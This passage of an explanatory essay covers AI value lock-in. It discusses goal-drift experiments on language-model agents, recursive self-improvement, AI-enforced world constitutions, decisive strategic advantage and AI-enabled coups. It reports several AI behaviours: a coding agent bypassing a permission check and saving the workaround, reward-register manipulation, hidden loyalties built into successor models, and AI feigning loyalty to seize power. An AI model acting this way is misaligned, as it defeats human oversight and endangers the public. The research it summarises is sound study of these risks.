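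De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two models under which each best predicts the other's movements and sensor readings. In the best translation found, the new ends correspond to the old ends, new position two to old position two, and new position four to old position three. The new middle position has no clear counterpart, so it counts as roughly half old position two and half old position three. The agent's goal translates well, with the new right end getting a value of 1 and everything else getting 0.

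The translation worked because the agent could see the right end. If the goal had been to stand at old position two, the same translation would have given new position two a value of 1 and the middle position a value of about 0.5, though the original goal implied nothing about a middle position. The search for a translation also started from random points and stopped at several different translations, and de Blanc kept the best from ten runs. Two copies of one agent with the same goals and evidence could therefore end up with different goals. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

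Goals that people care about are more like old position two than the end of the corridor. An AI whose goal was to protect every human being would have to translate that goal again once there were digital copies of people, or minds made from parts of several people, and no sensor reading would settle what counted as a human being. *Coherent Care*, an essay from the same research programme as *Understanding Trust*, names changes of ontology as a case its author still wants to understand.

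An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those remain meaningful whatever theory of the world it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a stand-in for what the builders want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins, which it can do without playing chess.

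Crises caused by new physics should become rarer as an agent's model of the world becomes more accurate, so most would happen during the period of rapid discovery. Concepts such as "person" or "consent" could cause trouble for longer, because they depend on what kinds of beings exist, and people and AI systems can keep creating new kinds.

### What experiments on goal drift have found

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well language-model agents keep to an assigned goal. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered a change. The drift score compared its investments with those it made without this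 pressure. If the share of its budget in stocks that served its assigned goal fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20 runs for each condition, and all four drifted to some degree. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

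In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test on models from 2025, usually with ten runs each, and added some harder conditions.

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 30 steps with profit as the goal | The 2025 models stayed near zero drift, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted |
| Takeover | A 2025 model continues for 10 steps from GPT-4o-mini's drifted record | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal |
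| Takeover after a temporary goal | GPT-4o-mini pursues low emissions for 32 steps and should then return to profit; a 2025 model takes over 10 steps later | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps |
| Reversal | One model pursues profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrite its instructions to demand low emissions | GPT and Gemini models switched; Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently didn't |

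The takeover tests most closely resemble one AI system replacing another. In the version with a temporary goal, most models identified the correct goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A successor can apparently understand its goal and still leave its predecessor's mistakes uncorrected.

These scores measure obedience to instructions, which isn't always good. In a second setting, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while the agents faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted from that instruction.

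None of these agents rewrote itself, since the models' weights stayed fixed and only their input text changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys what could happen when changes persist. In one example, a coding agent finds a way to bypass a permission check. If it saves the workaround as a reusable skill and gets a high score for finishing the task, later versions may use that skill. A new model trained on their work may then learn the habit without encountering the original problem. The system that judges updates can also change. If developers revise it using outputs that it approved earlier, its blind spots may grow with each round.

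There is evidence for parts of this process. Hidden harmful behaviour can survive later safety training, and a model can pass on a trait through generated data that never mentions it. But Gong and colleagues caution that such studies don't by themselves establish drift across updates, and they leave open whether protections that work at one stage survive a long series of different changes. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to its potential to produce further improvements. If the same is true of safety, testing each version separately may not be enough, because a version could pass every test and still have unsafe descendants.

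Small experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI's goals would survive many generations of rewriting. Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. If each generation carries an independent 1% risk of a lasting change in goals, the original goals have a 67% chance of surviving 40 generations, a 37% chance of surviving 100, and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. For the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, the risk per generation must be below about one in 9,500. Researchers would need roughly 28,000 independent trials without a failure to establish that with 95% confidence.

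Real generations wouldn't be independent. One error can make the next more likely, as with the saved workaround, while an outside check could catch errors before they build up. The number of generations also matters. If each one doubled capability, 40 would produce a trillionfold gain, and an AI near technological maturity would have little reason to keep rewriting itself. Most of the danger to its goals would then come during the intelligence explosion. The goals it had at the end would be much more likely to last, even if they differed from its original goals.

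### People who can edit their preferences

People may eventually face the same choice as Omohundro's agent. Today they can change their own preferences only clumsily, through means such as new friends, meditation or drugs. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, William MacAskill expects digital people to be the first to gain precise control, since their preferences would be in code or weights that they could edit. Advances in neuroscience might later give biological people the same control.

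MacAskill argues that some would use this power to fix their beliefs or preferences. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of one faith, so that no evidence could change their mind. A party member might adopt permanent loyalty to prove their commitment, and social pressure could push ordinary people to make their belief in their community's moral views unshakeable. Some preferences would last because the people who hold them would not want to change them. For example, someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no motive to undo the edit.

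Designed successors could also keep values from changing. Values have changed over the centuries partly because children don't fully share their parents' views. If most new minds are AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents can choose their children's preferences too, a generation could pass on its moral views intact. MacAskill worries that this would remove one source of moral progress, much as science might stall if every new scientist started out convinced of the old theories.

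The opposite argument is that a tool for editing preferences makes them easier to change. People might alter their tastes to suit a job, a marriage or a fashion. Earlier edits would also influence later ones, because they would have changed the person making the decision. Somebody might become more ambitious to succeed at work, and then remove the affection for old friends that takes up their evenings. The person who made the first edit might have been horrified by the second. Vinge's growing mind, which ends up feeling little kinship with its earlier self, could get there through steps that it approved one at a time. Designing children doesn't guarantee continuity between generations either, since parents may want children who are more successful than they are, not children who agree with them.

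Both effects could be real, with rapid change coming first and fixed preferences later. Suppose a very long-lived person edits themselves once a year, and each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being self-protecting and irreversible. The chance that they have made such an edit is 63% after 1,000 years and 95% after 3,000. With ten edits a year, they reach the same odds in a tenth of the time, so faster change also fixes preferences sooner. Like the argument against permanent unpredictability, this assumes that the risk stays constant, but people who had watched their friends become fanatics might grow more careful.

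A self-protecting preference can also fail, because it is as vulnerable to an ontological crisis as any other goal. Suppose a disciple has sworn to obey one teacher, who then makes two digital copies that disagree with each other. The disciple still has the preference and doesn't want to remove it, but it no longer determines whom to obey. A preference could last for millions of years only if it were precise enough to survive such surprises, or if it included a procedure for interpreting it.

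Which view is right therefore depends partly on whether it is technically possible for people to make an edit that does exactly what they intend, and to check that it did. If it isn't, frequent editing produces drift even among people who want to stay the same. If it is, the outcome depends on how many people choose to fix their preferences and how much power they have. The values that govern the world could be stable even while billions of people went on changing their minds, if one ruler, or one AI that commands the police, kept a single purpose. If power were widely shared, a minority with fixed preferences would have much less influence on the outcome, unless competition favoured them.

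## A constitution enforced by AI: the most detailed case for a permanent order

Suppose that after an intelligence explosion the major powers agree on one constitution for the whole world. It guarantees elections, bans weapons that could destroy civilisation and lists some basic rights. They then assign enforcement to AI systems that control more force than anybody else. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an arrangement like this could last millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The same methods would also work for a much worse constitution, such as one that forced everyone to obey a single family.

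The argument assumes AGI, but not AI smarter than people. First, the founders would have to record what they want in enough detail that later generations lose none of it. Then they would have to build an institution out of AI systems that keeps pursuing those goals and can survive any threat from nature or its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that this institution starts out with uncontested military and economic dominance because most of the world's powers set it up together. A single state or company might gain that dominance alone, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

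### A constitution that can answer questions

Written constitutions leave out most of what their authors thought. The Americans who banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in 1791 didn't explain how to apply the phrase to punishments they had never seen, and judges have argued about it ever since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible. Its authors still influence the world through their writing, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology.

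With AGI, the founders could leave behind a mind as well as a text. One way is whole-brain emulation, which means running a digital copy of a particular person's brain. Officials in the distant future could ask the copy about anything. If emulation proves too hard, the founders could teach an AI system what they meant. It could spend years going through borderline cases with them, such as how many votes a digital person should have after making 10,000 copies of themselves. It could also keep a huge store of information about the founders to help it predict their answers to questions they never considered.

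### Why the copies would stay accurate

A mind stored on a computer is a very long string of bits. Over a billion years, cosmic rays and faulty hardware would flip nearly every bit at least once. The simplest remedy is to store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day.

If each copy has a small chance p of flipping on any given day, the majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3p². With five copies, at least three must flip, and the probability is about 10p³. Because p is tiny, the two extra copies make an error billions of times rarer. The chance of error therefore falls exponentially as copies are added, while the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

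In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage a billion years would require, and one of the paper's writers worked it out. The calculation uses a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. For a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), it gives these results:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong within a billion years | Errors to expect in the whole petabyte |
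|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | Probably none (a 1 in 10,000 chance of any) |

The archive needs a separate defence against earthquakes and careless deletions. Suppose the institution keeps the whole archive at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and replaces a lost copy within a day. There is then a 99.96% chance that at least one site always has the archive throughout the billion years. Together the two precautions take 25 times as much storage as a single copy. That would be a lot of extra storage for all of a civilisation's data, but it is practical for a few crucial files, such as the minds that interpret the constitution. More efficient codes can also give the same protection with much less duplication.

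The stored minds also have to think, and in a long computation one mistake can lead to others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in the 1950s. The basic solution is to divide the computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on only the most common result. With N machines per step, the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly as e^(−cN), where c depends on how reliable the machines are. Over w steps, the total chance of an error is then at most

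w · e^(−cN)

To keep this constant as w grows, N only has to grow in proportion to log w. The whole computation therefore takes about w·log w operations, compared with w without protection. Going from a million steps to a trillion requires at most twice as many machines per step.

These methods work only if the data are digital and the failures are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it, so the copies need to be far apart as well as numerous. The methods also need people or machines to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for as long as the archive lasts.

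With copies all over the Earth, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy the institution. Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would mean an average wait of a million years. An AI institution should last longer than that. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust can block the sun for years and kill crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored fuel, and they wouldn't catch diseases. Computer viruses would be unlikely to evolve by accident, since evolution needs copying errors and there would be hardly any.

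### Enforcers that can't strike or mutiny

Every government so far has depended on people who could stop obeying it. If AI systems ran the power stations, collected the intelligence and commanded the weapons, a general strike or a mutiny by human soldiers would no longer threaten the institution. Opponents would have to do active harm, which the enforcers would be watching for.

All of this requires alignment, which remains unsolved, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort. They point out that human officials always have other desires, such as survival or status, while designers could perhaps build AI systems that pursue only the intended goal. Engineers could also test an AI system in simulated emergencies designed to tempt it, and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly. The AI systems wouldn't need to match the founders' values exactly.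 A system that enforces a ban on certain weapons can differ from the founders on borderline cases, as long as it stops every flagrant violation and mostly leaves ordinary life alone.

The most extreme form of enforcement would assign one AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with computing power probably similar to a human brain's. At that price, watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, it would fall a hundredfold in 8 to 26 years, reducing the total cost to about 7% of the world economy's 2022 output. A world economy that AI had made much richer could easily afford that.

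Much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from founding a rival somewhere in space. It also has to understand what it sees. A weaker AI system might follow every action of a much more capable one without understanding the purpose, so the institution might have to keep the best AI for itself and ban anything better. The three writers say they are most uncertain here about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might do wider damage in a centralised one. Redundant copies wouldn't help if they all ran the same vulnerable software.

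### Keeping the judges from drifting

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals. The enforcers have to keep learning to be useful, and their goals may not be stored separately from the rest of what they know. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore try to design an institution that stays the same even if its individual members sometimes change.

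Their most important idea is to have a fresh copy of the original AI judge decide each hard case. The institution keeps the original untouched, gives each copy the facts it needs, records the ruling and switches the copy off. If an AI instead rewrites itself repeatedly, with a 1% risk of drift per generation, it is almost certain to drift within a thousand generations. With restarts, if each case carries a 1% risk of corrupting the judge, the risk in the thousandth case is still only 1%. However, a single bad ruling could do permanent damage, especially if it changed the procedure for later cases.

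To catch bad rulings, the institution could run many copies of the judge, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the case. The copies could also advise on how to brief one another. If their answer depends on which argument they heard first, something has probably gone wrong. A majority vote removes most random errors. With 11 copies that each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong in about one case in 3,400.

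Some AI systems can't be restarted as often because their work requires long experience, so less experienced systems would supervise them. For example, an AI engineer that had designed reactors for a century might have to explain its decisions to a copy of itself from its first day at work. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could veto anything that looked catastrophic. They could also read a summary of what the experienced system now wants and judge whether it breaks a rule that they would never have wanted broken.

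A small group of judges would interpret the constitution, and the other enforcers would only have to want to do what those judges would say. Testing for that loyalty is easier than testing whether billions of AI systems share a complicated set of values. A loyal system also has a reason to ask for guidance when it meets an unfamiliar situation. But concentrating interpretation means that one corrupted source could mislead the whole institution, so the three writers suggest several sources that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

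Even this might not settle every question, because the judges might keep disagreeing or reach conclusions that horrify their less informed copies. A sufficiently cautious institution could then choose a safe but second-rate option and keep its AI systems away from the argument that caused the problem. The three writers also warn that constantly restarting minds could seriously wrong them if they have moral standing.

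### Why earlier orders ended

*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether each of the main reasons past governments changed or fell would still apply. This is its response to the objection that it may seem naive to expect a government to last a million years, since none ever has.

Many states fell to foreigners, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world institution would have no foreign rivals, unless it met aliens. Nobody has ever created a world government, but for most of history it wasn't technologically possible.

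Ageing and death are more disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. A totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it. While free countries exist, it must also let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling behind, and what they learn undermines their belief. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks this difficulty could disappear if no free countries were left for comparison, or if leaders lived much longer.

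Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule Russia today if his life-extension programme had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. When he removed that effect, authoritarian leaders stayed in power only about four years longer than the average of around 12. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as the dictator gets rid of them, then slowly rises again later. Few dictators die naturally in office, because their own colleagues usually remove them first.

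Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, because Sandberg's figure measures how long one person stays in office, while Caplan is mostly concerned with whether the next person believes the same things. The Soviet state outlasted Stalin by nearly four decades, but it became a different sort of state. An average can also hide rare extremes. If 99 out of 100 dictators gained nothing from eternal youth and the last one gained 400 years, the average gain would still be four years.

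Sandberg's estimate also assumes that dictators still need human colleagues. If those colleagues are the main danger, loyal AI enforcers would help a dictator more than a cure for ageing would, and the two together could help far more than either alone. A constitution with AI judges would have both advantages from the start.

New technology has often changed what people value. Farming brought large groups together, which favoured hierarchy over the more equal arrangements of earlier bands, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Inventions would stop having this effect at technological maturity. They might stop threatening the institution much earlier, because a new technology is unlikely to let a tiny faction defeat an opponent that already controls nearly everything.

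However, an institution can have more than one aim, and a new technology may bring them into conflict. Suppose the constitution tells its enforcers to stay in power, to obey the public and to leave people's beliefs alone. Then a new medium spreads an ideology that makes most people want to abolish the enforcers. The enforcers now have to break at least one of the three instructions. This is a problem for democratic constitutions in particular, since a tyranny would give only the first instruction.

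Finally, many governments have fallen to rebellion, either because the army and police joined the rebels or stood aside, or because the rebels defeated them. Aligned enforcers would do neither of the first two, and an overwhelming advantage in force would keep rebels from defeating them. People could still change the government by voting, if the constitution allowed it.

Even if these four causes were removed, there could be a fifth. But the list weakens the argument from history, because no past government has had both worldwide power and officials who never died or rebelled.

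### How confident the argument is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that people could preserve detailed values and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't show that they have excluded every source of change.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by stopping nearly all change. A trillion years is harder because the institution would need to leave Earth and might run into physical events that nobody has seen in a universe only about 13 billion years old. Leaving aside aliens, who could be at least as powerful as the institution, they think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. They regard a 20% chance that it is feasible as close to a minimum.

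All these judgements concern feasibility, not likelihood. Caplan guessed on Econlib (2008) that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This guess covers only one kind of order, and a thousand years is very short compared with the periods in *AGI and Lock-in*.

### Ways in and ways out

In the argument against permanent unpredictability, the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable order. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability of entering one is 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000.

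The calculation assumes that a stable order never ends. Suppose instead that the world enters one with a yearly chance a, and that each order fails with a yearly chance b. In the long run, entries and exits balance, so the share of time that the world spends in a stable order is

s = a / (a + b)

With a at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Yearly chance that the order fails | Share of time in a stable order | Average life of each order |
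|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 91% | 10,000 years |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1 million years |

The middle row shows why the phrase "stable most of the time" can mislead. A visitor would nearly always find a settled order that had lasted for thousands of years. Yet about 90 such orders would rise and fall in a million years, and the founders of the first would have no lasting influence unless later orders copied it. For one particular constitution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of failure must stay below about one in 9.5 million.

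Two things make a permanent order more likely than the table suggests. One is that some orders would last much longer than others. If 999 out of every 1,000 orders lasted 10,000 years on average and the remaining one lasted 10 million, that one would account for about half of all the time spent in stable orders. So even if most attempts at permanence fail, the world could eventually arrive at a durable order and stay in it.

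An order can also become safer as it ages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that founders could first make an institution secure for a few decades, then use that time to make it secure for centuries. If an institution has a 10% chance of failing in every century, it has only a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the institution has an 81% chance of never failing. But the risk could instead rise if the institution became complacent or accumulated enemies.

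The chance of entering a stable order can also change over time, and it may be highest soon after AGI arrives. If wars and shifts of power came as fast as AI could think, human leaders might see a century's turmoil in a year, and would want much more stability just to live out their lives safely. Once they had set up inspections and central enforcement, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort. Two rival governments that don't trust each other could also jointly design an AI whose goal is to uphold their compromise, and then give it the weapons to do so.

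### Whether immortal things stay the same

The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), that immortality doesn't prevent change. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it changes constantly and tends to stop working properly. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would sit in a separate module that learning couldn't affect.

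This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immortality is enough for a permanent order, as MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* sometimes seems to suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on much more than immortality. A nation replaces its citizens every century, has to compete with other nations, and usually contains many people who want it to change. An AI institution could avoid all three. The paper includes restarts, votes and supervision because an AI's values may not be separable from everything else it learns.

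The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. An old program still works on the machine it was written for, but it fails when the computers and programs around it change. Similarly, if the constitution's original judge were restarted after 100,000 years, it might have to learn about a new language, new sciences and several new kinds of person before it could understand a case, and any of that learning could alter its judgement. The three writers admit that it may be hard to tell whether a judge has drifted or has responded properly to new facts. Restarting the judge would therefore work worst during an intelligence explosion, when the institution would need it most, and best in a world that no longer changed much.

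### An error that every copy shares

Votes and restarts protect against accidents that affect only some copies, but not against a flaw in the original judge. A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so they check it, accept it, and fill their territory with something worthless.

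In the calculation with 11 judges, random mistakes made the majority wrong in one case in 3,400. If 1% of cases also contained an argument that could fool the original design, the majority would be wrong in at least one case in 100, and adding a million more copies wouldn't reduce that rate.

The reply in the discussion is that a careful civilisation would repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have different kinds of people and AI systems review it. The writer expects that competent, open-minded civilisations would probably get the right answer, at least where there is one, because it is hard to stay wrong forever when many people have unlimited time to find the mistake. This is plausible for mathematics but less reassuring for a constitution, because reviewers with different designs may also have slightly different values. Reviewers who think alike can all miss the same error, and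 if they think very differently, the founders have to decide which of them to trust.

### The price of refusing to think

An institution worried about bad arguments could try to avoid encountering them. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. The writer who describes this option in the discussion says it seems like a bad idea.

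It might not work, because, as the same commenter points out, nobody knows how to build a filter that recognises every argument capable of exploiting a flaw. Engineering also raises philosophical questions. An institution that develops a way to copy people has to decide whether switching off one of two identical copies is murder, and it can't put off the decision once the copies exist. To avoid such questions, it would have to halt technological development as well. That would make the constitution much easier to preserve, but if the halt came too early, the institution might never be able to leave Earth, where complex life will die out in one or two billion years.

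The commenter therefore thinks the important question is how much lock-in would sacrifice, rather than whether it is feasible. If the only reliable method wasted 99% of what the universe could offer, that would matter more than the fact that it worked. Some founders would accept the loss anyway. A ruler who cares only about staying in charge of Earth loses little by banning philosophy, while founders who want to do the most good possible could lose almost everything.

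If the founders do allow philosophy, moral views might instead converge, which is one of the possible futures that *AGI and Lock-in* lists. The result could still be extremely stable, but the founders' choice of constitution would have made little difference to it.

How much an institution has to give up also depends on what its constitution covers. Judges enforcing a ban on a few kinds of weapon need to know about physics and biology, but not about what makes a life go well. People under such a ban could keep changing their religions, economies and elected governments indefinitely. If the constitution instead required its enforcers to make everyone happy, they would have to answer every new question about what happiness is and who can have it, and the institution could drift with each answer.

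## A state or company that turns a lead into permanent rule

A state or company might not need anyone else's agreement to gain the dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. It might pull so far ahead in AI that nobody could stop it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could plausibly form this way. A state or company with a decisive lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on.

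Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace summarised the argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the historical races Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. No lead of that size has yet let anyone rule the world, so the argument depends on AI progress becoming fast enough that a lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage.

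### What a month's lead is worth

If two laboratories both double the capability of their AI every year and one is a month ahead, the leader's AI will always be about 6% more capable. The ratio stays constant because both grow exponentially at the same rate.

Accelerating growth is different. A simple formula for it is

x = 1/(T − t)

where x is capability, t is the number of months since the start, and T is the month in which the formula gives infinite capability. Suppose T is 24 for the leader and 25 for a rival.

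| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 23 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 23.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 times |

The rival is exactly one month behind the whole time, but the leader achieves more and more in a month.

Progress has to level off before capability becomes infinite, and then the rival catches up. If the limit is x = 10, the leader reaches it at month 23.9 and the rival at month 24.9. The leader is at least twice as capable as the rival for about eight weeks, and at least five times as capable for about three of those weeks. To rule permanently, the leader would have to use those weeks to do something that the rival couldn't undo after catching up.

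The United States had a comparable opportunity after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have survived the bombing too. The American government never tried, and its monopoly ended in 1949. Most governments would refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. Bostrom expects that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive lead.

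### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive lead without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then accelerate, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. In his simplest model, a country's output is

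Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. This is the earlier formula in another form. A country that starts out 4% larger than its neighbour pulls away just as the leader does in the table, even if both have the same technology.

The model leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow together as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to do that. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and AI might raise the United States above half on its own. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25% to about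 73%.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But if this reduced everyone's output by two thirds, the leader's share of the total would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every few months would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to bargain for better terms.

Davidson finds copying a much more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can imitate it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train models on the answers of a model they rent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers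 in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots there. The American government could ban such exports, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry about the precedent, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might prevent that, and within a single country the government could stop it.

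Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. To make its lead permanent, it would have to take resources that nobody could take back, such as most of the Sun's energy, before the others caught up.

A single company would need to grow faster still. Suppose it briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, it would have to double these assets every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that its chances were better than this suggests, because a burst of software progress might first give it far more capable AI to design its factories.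 The company would still need a government willing to let a private firm build that much industrial power.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled when a lead between two rival blocs lasts. The leader uses its AI more widely, which generates experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Copying and saturated markets work against this. Suppose the technology doesn't directly improve itself and chips are plentiful. The gap then keeps widening if

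u · v > a · b

where u is how strongly wider use improves the technology, v is how strongly better technology widens use, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If a is 15% and b is 20%, their product is 0.03. With u and v both at 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the gap widens. With both at 0.15 it is about 0.02, and the follower catches up.

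A chip shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use more AI and earn still more.

In Sytsma's simulations, the follower eventually caught up in only about 20% of runs. The leader became a hundred times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment responded. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has data on u or v and Sytsma drew each at random between 0 and 1. Those ranges strongly favour the leader, since at their midpoints u · v is 0.25, more than twice the largest value of a · b that the simulations allowed. The effect of a longer head start is more informative than the percentages, because it made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up, which depended on the strength of the feedback.

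In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up further AI progress. In nearly all the others, the gap came from reinvestment in hardware. A very large lead could therefore develop without recursive self-improvement, but in this model it seldom did within 20 years.

### Taking power inside the leading country

A country that outgrows the rest of the world might still be a democracy, with power spread among millions of people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could take control of such a country. AI soldiers and officials that never disobey could protect a constitution, but they would also let a dictator rule without anyone else's consent.

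The three writers worry about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow presidential orders, and its designers might not specify what it should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might have one generation of systems build a secret loyalty into the next, until the armed forces were using compromised systems. A group with far better AI than anyone else might break into military systems or secretly build its own weapons. It might also use its AI for propaganda and legal strategy to dismantle a democracy by more familiar means.

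A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

A coup could also solve a problem that Davidson sees for a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world. Companies in a free economy want to sell their technology abroad, and many citizens would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that ran the government and much of the economy through obedient AI could block the sales. But if the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, they might help with the coup and then take power themselves.

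The three writers think that countermeasures could make the risk very low. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, so their timing matters. While no one knows who will be able to stage a coup, even powerful people have reason to want protection from one another.

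### Ten secure years

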